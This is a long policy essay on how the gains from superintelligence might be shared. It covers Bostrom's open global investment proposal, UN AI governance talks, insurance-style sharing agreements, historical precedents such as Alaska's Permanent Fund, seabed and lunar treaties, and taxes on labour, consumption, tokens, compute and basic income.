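A country that cannot build AI could buy part of a company that does. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including rivals of the host country. A cap, perhaps 20%, would limit each country's stake. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, but shares with more votes might be available only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The host government would still regulate the company but would promise not to nationalise it, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell.

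Bostrom wants to make that promise hard to break. The host could write it into laws and treaties, and the company could put some of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host reneged. He also suggests giving cryptographic keys to a group of countries. If 15 countries each held a key, and the data centres ran only while at least six kept sending approval, any ten could shut them down by withholding it. Rich and powerful investors in the host country would have their own reasons to defend shareholders' rights. These protections are stronger than a promise of aid because they rely on property law that already works. But a government that controlled a superintelligence might no longer fear lawsuits or the loss of a few foreign data centres.

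A poorer state would have to buy its stake with money, the resource it has least of. Suppose it invests $10 per person in an AI company worth $2 trillion. If the company's value grows fiftyfold, each person's stake will be worth $500. Norway's state fund could invest $3,000 per citizen by using 1% of its assets, and that stake would grow to $150,000. Timing also matters because buyers pay the market price. If a country waits until everyone expects superintelligence, most of the gain may already have gone to earlier shareholders.

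Bostrom admits that people in low-income countries would have very little influence, but asks what realistic alternative there is. Charities and governments could buy shares on their behalf. If the United States nationalised AGI, 95.8% of the world's people would own none of it. He calculates that the global Gini coefficient for ownership would then be about 0.96, even if all Americans had equal stakes, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 under worldwide share ownership. That supports open investment over an American monopoly, but both figures are close to the maximum of 1, and the poorest half of the world would own almost nothing in either case.

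Shares would not guarantee access to the technology either. Bostrom thinks the host country might restrict AI exports on security grounds, so foreign shareholders could receive dividends from technology they were not allowed to use. He compares his model with an international laboratory like CERN and with Intelsat, a satellite consortium in which member states had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. An international project could be fairer, but he thinks it would take longer to set up and that secrets would be harder to keep. He intends open investment mainly for the period before full superintelligence, after which governance might need to change fundamentally.

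### The UN process

All countries can already discuss AI at the United Nations. The General Assembly established a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 independent members in 2025. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations to the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. The second will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026).

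The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs found emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights, and the need for cooperation. The area on divides includes a call for sustained investment, but nothing in the list obliges anyone to pay.

In New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries obtain AI skills, data and computing power (UN News). He described the target as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. It is about 44 cents for each person in the developing world. Contributions would be voluntary, since member states had asked him only for "innovative voluntary financing options". According to his 2025 report, private investors are unlikely to fill the gap because returns in the countries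 with the least AI capacity are often too low for the risk. The money would therefore have to come from taxes, aid or philanthropy.

The United States opposes anything stronger. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said at a Security Council meeting in September 2026 that talks between countries about AI must not turn into "global governance". Poorer states can outvote the United States in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions can't compel a member to fund AI abroad.

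These countries might have more success charging for data that AI companies want. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, told the Geneva meeting that governments should treat training data as a sovereign resource, so that each country controls how others use its data and shares in the benefits (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, South Centre, 2026). Companies have already copied much of the public internet, so governments have little left to sell there. Hospital records, crop surveys and recordings of languages that rarely appear online are better candidates, as long as AI developers still need them and the people in those records agree.

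## Whether to settle the rules before or after

Countries that want to charge AI companies for data have to do it while the companies still need the data. Timing also matters for every plan to share the gains from superintelligence. Until someone builds it, nobody can be sure who will own it, so people who might lose have a reason to agree to share. Once it exists, its owner will know how much they would give up by sharing, but everyone will also know more about what good rules would look like.

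### Sharing as insurance

A homeowner might sensibly pay $500 a year to insure against fires that would cost her $300 a year on average, because losing the house would hurt her far more than the premium does. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to superintelligence. Most people value an extra dollar less the richer they are, and nobody knows who will get rich from it, so almost everyone would benefit from agreeing now to transfer some of the winners' gains to the losers.

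Suppose ten parties, which could be companies or countries, have equal chances of building superintelligence. The winner will hold 991 units of wealth and the others 1 each. Economists often measure what wealth is worth to its owner by its natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount each time wealth doubles. On this measure, 991 units are worth about 6.9 and 1 unit is worth 0. Before anyone knows who will win, the gamble is worth

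(1/10) × ln 991 + (9/10) × ln 1 ≈ 0.69

to each party. An equal split would give each of them 100 units, worth about 4.6, so all ten should agree to it. They should even accept a guarantee of slightly more than 2 units each, because 2 units for certain are worth about as much as the gamble.

Once the winner has its 991 units, keeping the agreement would take it from 6.9 to 4.6, so it will refuse if it can. The parties therefore have to agree beforehand, and someone has to be able to enforce the agreement afterwards.

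The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse make the same argument about countries (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*). They think the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. This gives each an incentive to promise now that it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins, but a country that has already won no longer has that incentive.

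### What the example assumes

The logarithm matters a great deal because a party that valued every unit equally would be indifferent between the gamble and the equal split, since both give it 100 units on average. Someone who wanted to dominate others might prefer the gamble. Bostrom and colleagues think most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. That is probably true of most people, but presidents and company founders would negotiate the agreement, and many of them rose by taking risks that were unlikely to succeed.

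The example also makes insurance look extremely valuable because it gives the losers almost nothing. A sharing rule could waste 98% of the total wealth before the parties preferred the gamble. In the forum post *In Defense of ASI Socialism*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) similarly argues that an equal system only 1% as efficient as capitalism would still provide a very good standard of living after superintelligence. But if the winner got 550 units and each loser got 50, the parties would reject a sharing rule that wasted more than about 36% of the total. More waste is worth tolerating when the losers would fare worse without an agreement.

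Some parties may also expect to win. The table shows the smallest guaranteed amount one party should accept, given how likely it thinks it is to win, and how much that would leave for the others.

| Party's chance of winning | Smallest guarantee it should accept | Left for each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 111 |
| 50% | 31 | 108 |
| 90% | 497 | 56 |
| 99% | 925 | 8 |

A party should reject an equal split once it thinks its chance of winning is above about 67%. It should still accept an unequal one, and even a party that is 99% sure of winning should give up 66 of its 991 units to avoid the remaining risk. Overconfidence is a bigger obstacle to agreement. If three companies each believe they have a 70% chance of winning, all three will reject an equal split, although at least two of them must be wrong.

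The most serious problem is that some parties have no chance of winning. Suppose only two of the ten could win, with equal chances. If they agreed to split the winnings between themselves, each would have 496 units, worth 6.2. Sharing with all ten is worth only 4.6 to them, so they have no selfish reason to include the other eight. The real world looks more like this version. The United States and China might insure each other, but nobody expects Kenya to build the first superintelligence, so it has no chance of winning to offer in return for a share. Its claim has to rest on fairness, including compensation for the risks its people run, or on whatever bargaining power it has.

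Rich investors may not need the agreement either if they can buy shares in every leading AI company, because they would profit whichever one wins. But they cannot easily buy into private companies, and Bostrom and colleagues add that prices may change too quickly for investors to adjust. Shares would also not help much if the winner stopped respecting property rights, so investors who worry about that have a reason to want a binding agreement too.

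### A small share of a much larger economy

Bostrom and colleagues also argue that extreme growth would make sharing cheap. Their figure of $40,000 a year for everyone assumes 7.6 billion people, so the payments would total about $304 trillion, or 5% of a world output of roughly $6,000 trillion. They describe this economy as 50 to 75 times larger because world output in 2017 was $128 trillion after adjusting for differences in prices, but $81 trillion at market exchange rates.

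This is roughly six doublings. World output per person doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that after human-level machine intelligence, the economy could double every year or even every month.

If the economy grew less, the payment would be smaller. If output were ten times its 2017 level, 5% of it would pay everyone about $5,300 a year at market exchange rates. With no growth, 5% would pay about $530. An advantage of promising a percentage in advance is that nobody has to predict how large the economy will become.

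A very rich state might need to give away only 0.1% of its output to provide everyone in the world with an excellent quality of life. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that it would then matter much less whether the state gave 1% or 10% than whether it gave anything. They therefore put special weight on a guaranteed minimum.

But if sharing would be so cheap, a mildly generous owner might do it later without a rule. The case for an early rule depends on the chance that the owner won't be even mildly generous, or will always have something else to spend the money on. Two rival superpowers, for example, might spend every spare dollar on weapons and chips, however rich they became.

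### Opportunities that close early

MacAskill and Moorhouse think some opportunities to prepare will close before superintelligence arrives. The argument for waiting is that if superintelligence turns out to be safe, people can ask it how to share the benefits, and if it takes over, no sharing rule will matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. For example, they see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late enough for advanced AI to help manage it.

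People could use AI that falls short of superintelligence to seize a government or an AI company. A later superintelligence would not help restore the balance of power, because those people would control it. Today, almost everyone in the United States might agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. The people who could gain that power will have more reason to oppose restrictions as it becomes clearer who they are.

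Negotiations also take time, and smarter machines may not speed them up much, since governments still have to consult and ratify. States negotiated the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea for nine years before adopting it in 1982, and it took effect 12 years later. If the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, a treaty that took as long would come far too late. Politicians and chief executives also usually stay in their jobs for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may already be in office.

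Workers at AI companies may lose their influence sooner than most people. Today researchers can refuse to work for a company that won't commit to sharing its profits or limiting its power. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers form a union for purposes like this, but expect most of the union's leverage to disappear once AI does the research.

Early decisions can also set precedents. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect states to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and note that the last significant one has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. That durability makes early action more valuable if the rule is good, but a bad rule could last just as long.

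### The case for waiting

Rules are hard to draft for machines that nobody has built, and people who wait will know more. For example, a legislature that decided in 2027 to share only the profits from software would miss most of the money if, as Growiec and colleagues expect, income later shifted to chips and robots.

The value of the extra information depends on whether a legislature could still use it. Suppose a legislature must choose between two sharing rules that are equally likely to be right. The right rule would give the public 100 and the wrong one 20, so choosing now gives 60 on average. Waiting would reveal the right rule, but the legislature would have only a probability q of still being able to pass it. If the public gets nothing when it can't, waiting gives 100q on average, which is better only if q is above 60%. If there were also a 50% chance of correcting a wrong early rule,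 choosing now would give 80 on average, and q would have to be above 80%.

This favours early rules that legislators can correct, although rules that are easy to correct are also easy for a rich owner to weaken.

Making the rule permanent has its own dangers. If a treaty gave equal, permanent shares to everyone alive in 2027, people born in 2028 would get nothing unless somebody left them a share. Bostrom and colleagues warn that governments might rush through badly designed regulation during rapid change, or that good regulation might fail to keep up. AI could make such mistakes harder to undo. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine machines that enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both sides come to regret it.

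An early rule might also slow progress. Suppose an AI project costs $100 billion and has a one-in-five chance of bringing in $600 billion. It brings in $120 billion on average, so investors might fund it. If a law takes 20% of the revenue, the average falls to $96 billion and investors won't fund it. Any medicines the project would have produced then arrive later or not at all.

But waiting may not reassure investors. They may be more reluctant to invest if they expect a future government to take an unknown share than if they know the share will be 10%. A rule that applied only to returns far above what they had hoped for would also deter few of them.

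Perhaps the most attractive reason to wait is that advanced AI might help people design better institutions. It could predict the effects of a policy and find deals that human negotiators had missed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two governments could let AI delegates exchange secrets, work out an agreement and then forget everything except the agreement. AI might also verify that each side was keeping its promises, or restrict both sides' automated armies so that neither could break the treaty by force. That would help solve the problem of the winner who refuses to pay, but only if both governments accepted the restrictions before one was far ahead.

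Better advice will not help if the people in power ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that governments already have access to impartial experts, yet often choose advisers for their loyalty or ideology. It's also possible that only a few company leaders could use a superintelligence, and they might ask it how to keep their wealth.

The disagreement over sharing also may not come from a lack of information. Ryan-Baylon, replying to Charlie_Guthmann, doubted that a superintelligence would make the problem of just distribution disappear, because that would require people to disagree only about facts. Two people could agree on what a tax would do and still disagree about whether it was fair. Waiting can improve a forecast of how much money there will be, but people will still have to decide who should get it.

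Some early rules can keep a decision open. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement that, at least for a time, nobody sends probes to settle other star systems without widespread approval. People could then use superintelligence to consider how to divide the resources of those systems before anyone had taken them. A similar rule on Earth might stop an AI company from buying up scarce minerals or sites for power stations before a legislature had decided who should benefit. Such a rule would require less foresight than a complete plan for sharing resources, but the company would have just as much reason to break it.

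### Alaska's oil money

Alaskans decided to save part of a windfall before most of it arrived. Companies found a huge oilfield at Prudhoe Bay in 1968. The next year, the state raised $900 million from drilling leases, and it soon spent most of that money. In November 1976, voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the fund's principal but not spend it. Oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline in June 1977.

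The fund began with $734,000 and grew to $91.9 billion by the middle of 2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The $3.8 billion it paid the state was about two-thirds of the revenue the state could spend as it liked.

Its best-known feature, the annual dividend to residents, has much weaker protection. The state first paid it in 1982, and an ordinary law sets out a formula based on the fund's earnings. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the payment, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that the legislature did not have to fund the full amount. Legislators now argue over the amount every year. In 2026 they chose to pay nearly 600,000 people $1,000 each, plus $200 for energy costs (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). The $1,000 dividends cost about $600 million, less than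 a sixth of what the fund paid out to the state.

The principal is not fully protected either. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that, for the second year running, the state moved none of the fund's earnings into the principal to make up for inflation, so the principal will buy less even though nobody spent it.

Alaska's experience supports the argument for acting early, but it was an easier case than superintelligence. Voters knew where the oil was and that the state owned the land above it. They had to choose between spending and saving, but they did not have to take a fortune from someone who already controlled it.

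### Minerals on the deep seabed

The seabed is closer to the insurance example. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that technologically advanced countries might take the minerals of the deep ocean floor for themselves. He proposed treating the seabed beyond national borders as the common heritage of mankind. At the time, many people expected mining to begin within a decade or two.

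Part XI of the 1982 Law of the Sea convention turned this principle into detailed rules. It created an international mining company, the Enterprise, and limited production to protect countries with mines on land. It also required private miners to transfer technology to the Enterprise and to developing countries. *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* recounts that President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention because of Part XI. Most other industrialised countries signed but did not ratify it.

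By 1990 it was clear that nobody would mine the deep seabed commercially before the next century. The UN's history of the revision, *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, describes four years of talks intended to bring in the industrialised countries. The resulting 1994 agreement overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict. It dropped the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology. The negotiators also thought it imprudent to write new detailed rules on some financial questions, so they settled for general principles until mining was near. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) could take effect only if at least seven states with a stake in early seabed mining joined, including five developed ones. It took effect in 1996.

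The International Seabed Authority, which administers the system, has 171 member states plus the European Union. It has authorised exploration but no commercial mining, and its members still have not agreed on mining rules or on how to share the benefits (Research Institute for Sustainability, 2026, *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?*). Nearly 60 years after Pardo's speech, there have been no mining profits to share with poorer countries. More than 40 governments now support a moratorium on environmental grounds (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026, *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium*).

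The United States never ratified the convention or the 1994 agreement, and it may allow mining without the Authority's permission. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied under a 1980 American law to mine in international waters. In November 2026 it said it expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, 2026, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*). If it gets the permit, the rules for sharing the gains from mining will be seriously tested for the first time, just as there are gains to share.

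Other parts of the same convention have worked much better. One gives every coastal state control of the resources within 200 nautical miles of its shore. The United States accepts that rule although it is not a party to the convention, and its own zone is one of the largest in the world.

### The Moon

States have made two early agreements about the Moon, with very different results. They signed the first, the Outer Space Treaty, in January 1967, two and a half years before anyone walked there. It bars every country from claiming the Moon as territory. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined while they were racing to get there first, and China joined later. Neither superpower could be sure of winning, so each had reason to welcome a rule that stopped the other from claiming the Moon.

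The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further by declaring the Moon's natural resources the common heritage of mankind and committing its parties to set up an international system for them once mining is about to become feasible. That system is supposed to share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries. The agreement left the details for later, which avoided one of the mistakes in Part XI.

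This did not persuade the countries most likely to mine the Moon. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and France and India signed but have not ratified. The agreement took effect in 1984 and had 17 parties at the start of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*. Saudi Arabia gave notice in January 2023 that it was leaving, the first time any state had withdrawn from one of the five UN space treaties (McGill's *The Moon Agreement*).

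Less than six months earlier, Saudi Arabia had signed the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of non-binding principles. The accords allow countries to extract resources and do not require them to share the proceeds. Ireland was due to become the 65th signatory in May 2026, according to Behind the Black's *Botswana to sign the Artemis Accords*.

### Why some early rules lasted

Acting early was not enough to make these rules work. The Moon Agreement came decades before anyone could mine the Moon, but the major spacefaring countries did not join. The seabed negotiators later won over most industrialised countries, but only by giving up much of what poorer countries had gained in 1982. The Outer Space Treaty lasted because the two likely winners joined, and it required restraint from them rather than money. This fits the insurance argument, which implies that when only two parties have a realistic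 chance of winning, they will protect themselves from each other and leave everyone else with little.

The level of detail only partly explains which rules lasted. Part XI was too specific about an industry that did not yet exist, and the 1994 agreement fixed some of that. But the Moon Agreement was vague and still failed, while Alaska's amendment sets an exact minimum percentage and has lasted for 50 years. A percentage is easy to apply to any amount of income, whereas a production limit depends on forecasts of prices and demand, which can be badly wrong.

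It also helps if people begin to benefit soon. Alaskans received their first dividends within six years of the vote, and in 1999 more than 80% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on state government. No country has received a payment from seabed mining that it would be angry to lose. When Alaska later ran short of money, it paid less than the full dividend despite the dividend's popularity, but the constitution has kept legislators from spending the principal.

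These are only a few cases, and in none of them did one party become powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Alaska's legislators obey the state's courts, and even the United States has to consider how other countries would respond if it allowed mining on the seabed. The owner of a superintelligence might not have to worry about courts or other countries, which strengthens the case for making the owner pay in advance.

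## Taxes and cash payments

Taxing owners is the most familiar way to make them pay, and sending everyone an equal payment is the simplest way to share the money. But most governments now collect much of their money from workers, and that revenue would shrink just as more people needed help.

### Why taxes on wages would run out

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that about three quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. Employers pay a payroll tax on each employee but not on an AI that does the same job, so replacing the employee also cuts the tax bill. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) notes that payroll taxes fund retirement and health programmes for the people who are losing work.

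Taxes on AI companies do not yet fill the gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit, so they pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, but Ramzanali reports that they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

A higher tax rate on wages would not solve the problem for long. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output:

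(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the capital share, and ε measures how much less people work when a tax reduces their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces work by about 5%. The formula then gives these limits:

| Capital share | Tax rate on wages that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% |
| 70% | 87% | 26% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% |
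| 99% | 99.5% | 1% |

All American taxes together raise about 25% of output. Once the labour share fell below about 29%, no tax on wages could raise that much, and voters would probably reject the necessary rates long before then.

A small share of a much larger economy can still be a lot of money. In the earlier example of ten people, AI raised output from 100 to 1,000 and cut the labour share from 60% to 5%. The maximum revenue from a wage tax would then rise from 46 to 49, so the government could keep its old budget, but only by taking 98% of wages. It would collect nothing from the owners, who would have almost all the new income.

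### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, AI does most of the work, but people still do most of the consuming. The government should then rely mainly on consumption taxes, such as Europe's value-added tax. These apply when people spend money, whether it came from a wage, a dividend or an inheritance. A constant consumption tax at rate τ has the same effect as taxing both wages and existing wealth at τ/(1 + τ). At 25%, for example, someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods, as if the government had taken 20% of the money.

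Unlike a tax on investment income, a constant consumption tax does not discourage saving. Suppose investments return 10% a year. With a 25% consumption tax, someone who saves $100 gives up $80 worth of goods today and gets $88 worth next year, which is still 10% more. A 50% tax on investment income would cut the return to 5%, so people would build fewer of the machines that make the economy richer.

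Korinek and Lockwood would therefore leave the ordinary return on capital untaxed where possible and tax economic rent heavily. The owner of the station coffee stall would have opened it even if coffee sold for only $4, so a tax on the extra $2 would not close it. In practice, rent is hard to tell apart from a reward for risk, because an AI company with enormous profits may be the one success among ten companies that its investors funded.

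Consumption taxes also appeal to people who doubt that AI will transform the economy. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, opposes special taxes on AI but supports a shift towards taxing consumption whatever happens. Korinek and Lockwood roughly estimate that a 37.5% consumption tax could replace every existing American tax.

The weakness of a consumption tax is that very rich people spend little of their income. In the ten-person example, after AI arrives, the large owner receives 670 and each of the nine small owners receives 36.7. If the large owner spends a tenth of this income and the small owners spend all of theirs, a 25% consumption tax takes 2% of the large owner's income and 20% of each small owner's. Sharing the revenue equally among all ten would leave each small owner less than 1 better off.

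The owner would pay more tax when they eventually spent the fortune. Until then, they could still use it to buy companies and political influence, so a consumption tax does little to reduce the danger that wealth becomes political control. Korinek and Lockwood accept that if consumption taxes cannot go high enough, the government should also tax ordinary returns on capital, even if this slows growth somewhat.

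### Harvesting from AI

In the second stage, AI systems use much of what they produce themselves. They might pursue goals of their own, or belong to a few people who already have everything they want to buy and reinvest the rest. A consumption tax would then leave most of the economy untaxed.

Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme case in which AI owns all the capital and people live entirely on taxes. The government is like someone with a growing forest, who can cut more trees now or leave more to grow. If people value consumption by its logarithm, the best constant tax rate is

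1 − β,

where β is the weight people give to next year's well-being relative to this year's. Economists commonly put β at about 0.96, which gives a tax of 4% a year.

That 4% falls on the whole stock of capital plus its return, so it is much heavier than a 4% tax on profits. Suppose AI owns capital worth $1,000 billion, which grows to $1,200 billion in a year after the AI has paid for its own projects. The tax takes $48 billion, or 24% of the year's gain, and leaves $1,152 billion to grow. A 10% tax would raise $120 billion in the first year, but the stock would grow by only 8% a year, compared with 15% under the 4% tax. After about 15 years, the 4% tax would raise more every year. But if the capital grew by only 5% before tax, even the 4% tax would take $42 billion of a $50 billion gain.

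The 4% figure depends on the assumptions. If people cared more about a steady income over time, they would want to take more now, because they would expect to be much richer later. Korinek and Lockwood calculate a rate of about 11% for one such case, with the same 20% growth. A more patient society would choose a lower rate, leaving people alive today with less so that those who come later could have more.

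The model also assumes that the AI spends the same fraction of its resources whatever the tax, and that it pays in full. A superintelligence that owned the whole economy might hide its assets or refuse to hand them over. The result is more useful for taxing AI that still obeys the law, or for a government or charity that runs the AI itself and has to decide how much to pay out. A harvesting tax could be collected through the corporate tax system, which already covers entities that are not people, but that system now largely exempts the ordinary return on capital, which a harvesting tax would have to take.

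### Taxes on tokens, robots, chips and electricity

Legislators have mostly proposed narrower taxes. Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that the debate turned to which tax to choose before lawmakers had settled what problem they wanted to solve. The purpose matters because a tax can raise a lot of money without saving any jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows that a flat tax on profits does not change a company's decision to automate. If replacing a worker adds $10,000 a year to profits, a 30% tax still leaves $7,000, so the company goes ahead. A charge of $12,000 a year on each robot would make the replacement unprofitable, so the company would keep the worker.

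| Tax | What it falls on | What it discourages | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Use of AI models | Using AI, or only consumers' use if businesses are exempt | Under-report use or run a private model |
| Robot tax | Each robot, or the income from it | Automation, including useful automation | Design machines that fall outside the definition |
| Compute tax | Chips or calculations | Building and using data centres | Compute abroad or write more efficient software |
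| Energy tax | Data centres' electricity | Power use, including for ordinary computing | Compute abroad or use less power |
| Wealth tax | What a person owns, minus debts | Saving and investment | Move abroad or undervalue private companies |

Bill Gates proposed a robot tax in 2017, and ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) traces today's calls for a compute tax to that idea. Robots are hard to count because a machine with six arms could be one robot or six. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* sees the same problem with tokens.

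The main economic objection to robot and compute taxes is that they fall on the tools of production. A tax on ovens makes a bakery use too few ovens, whereas a tax on bread leaves it free to bake in the cheapest way. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht considers a compute tax about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards of public finance, though he grants that it makes sense for someone who simply wants less AI. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save compute and robot taxes for the second stage. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) disclose in *Future tax policy* that Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the company had no input into their analysis, and the objection to taxing tools dates from 1971.

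There are exceptions. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that a robot tax could encourage inventors to build machines that help workers instead of replacing them, at least while labour is still valuable. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), a short paper by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, finds that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs.

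Electricity is the easiest of these things to measure, because data centres already have meters. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen. A hypothetical tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise about $88 million a year from a one-gigawatt data centre running constantly at full power. That would be useful to a town, but such a centre costs tens of billions of dollars to build, so the tax would capture very little of a superintelligence's profits.

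### The case for a token tax

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) defend the token tax in their position paper, *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies already bill many customers by the token. Under a 10% tax, a company would owe 10 cents for every $1 it billed. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the AI, so countries with no AI companies or data centres would also receive some.

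Companies might misreport their token counts, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways and models produce reasoning that customers never see. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check the reported counts against their own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. The first two methods don't work reliably yet. A company could also avoid the tax by running an open model on its own computers, so Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international register of advanced chips.

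The proposed tax would fall only on final consumers, so that it does not discourage investment in AI. But this exempts much of the activity that replaces workers. The law firm in Nairobi that replaced a $6,000-a-year clerk with a $600-a-year subscription would owe nothing. Even if Kenya taxed business use at 10%, it would collect $60 a year from the firm, compared with $900 from the clerk if she had paid 15% of her salary in tax.

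Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing calculations partly because software keeps getting more efficient. If a developer halves the calculations needed to write 1,000 tokens, a tax on calculations falls by half, but the number of tokens stays the same. But the tax they propose is a percentage of the bill, so it would shrink too if the developer passed the saving on to customers. A fixed charge per token would avoid this, but it would make up a growing share of the price as tokens got cheaper.

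Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to reduce inequality in the short run, possibly by more than a general tax on capital, because fewer people own AI than own capital. In the long run they expect it to raise almost nothing, since income would move from software to chips and robots. As discussed earlier, that shift may take longer than their model suggests, but a government that relied on a token tax would need to be ready to tax the hardware as well.

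They also discuss a proposal to auction permits to build robots and chips and pay the proceeds to every citizen. The auction would work much like a tax on physical capital, but would be harder to avoid because builders would have to buy permits before building anything.

U.S. Representative Greg Casar has proposed a tax on AI tokens that would pay for jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Taxes are easier to pass than other federal AI laws because the Senate can approve them by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. A later Congress could repeal the tax by the same procedure.

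### Paying everyone a basic income

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Paying $12,000 a year to each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States would cost $4.1 trillion, or about 13% of national output. All American taxes together now raise about 25% of national output, so they would have to rise by about half unless the payment replaced other spending.

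According to Growiec and colleagues, trials generally find that a basic income improves people's well-being and financial security and reduces their work only a little, but no country has adopted one permanently. The trial results offer some reassurance to a government that wants to help people through a few years of disruption. They are less relevant to full automation, when nobody would need people to keep working. Trial participants can usually still find a job, and they don't have to worry about who will fund the payments for the rest of their lives.

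Some economists would rather make payments conditional on work. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, who found that this makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as daily structure, or benefits for others, such as political stability.

A basic income also has to grow. If average income started at $90,000 and rose by 10% a year, a fixed payment of $12,000 would fall from 13% of average income to 2% within 20 years. Adjusting the payment for inflation would protect what it buys, but recipients would still fall far behind in competing for scarce things such as land. Linking it to average wages, as the United States does when it calculates new retirees' pensions, could be even worse if wages stagnated while the economy boomed. Growiec and colleagues suggest linking it to total output or to capital. They expect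 owners to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than their own income.

### Whether equal payments reduce inequality

Growiec and colleagues claim that a basic income on its own does not change inequality, because adding the same amount to everyone's income leaves the variance unchanged. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. On the street where five households earn $25,000 and five earn $75,000, each household's income is $25,000 from the mean, and it would still be $25,000 from the mean if every household received another $25,000 from outside the street.

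| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lower income | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Higher income | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Gap | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The gap and the variance stay the same, so the claim is correct about absolute differences. But the richer households used to earn three times as much as the poorer ones and now earn twice as much. The Gini falls by a third because it measures differences relative to average income. Growiec and colleagues concede in a footnote that the Gini would be "slightly affected", which understates the change in this case. The variance in their equations would also fall, from 0.25 to 0.11, because they divide each income by the average.

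They are still right on the broader point that the money has to come from someone, and that who pays affects the result at least as much as the payment does. If the households on the street funded the payments with a 25% tax on all their income, they would end up with $31,250 and $68,750. The income gap and the Gini coefficient would both shrink by a quarter.

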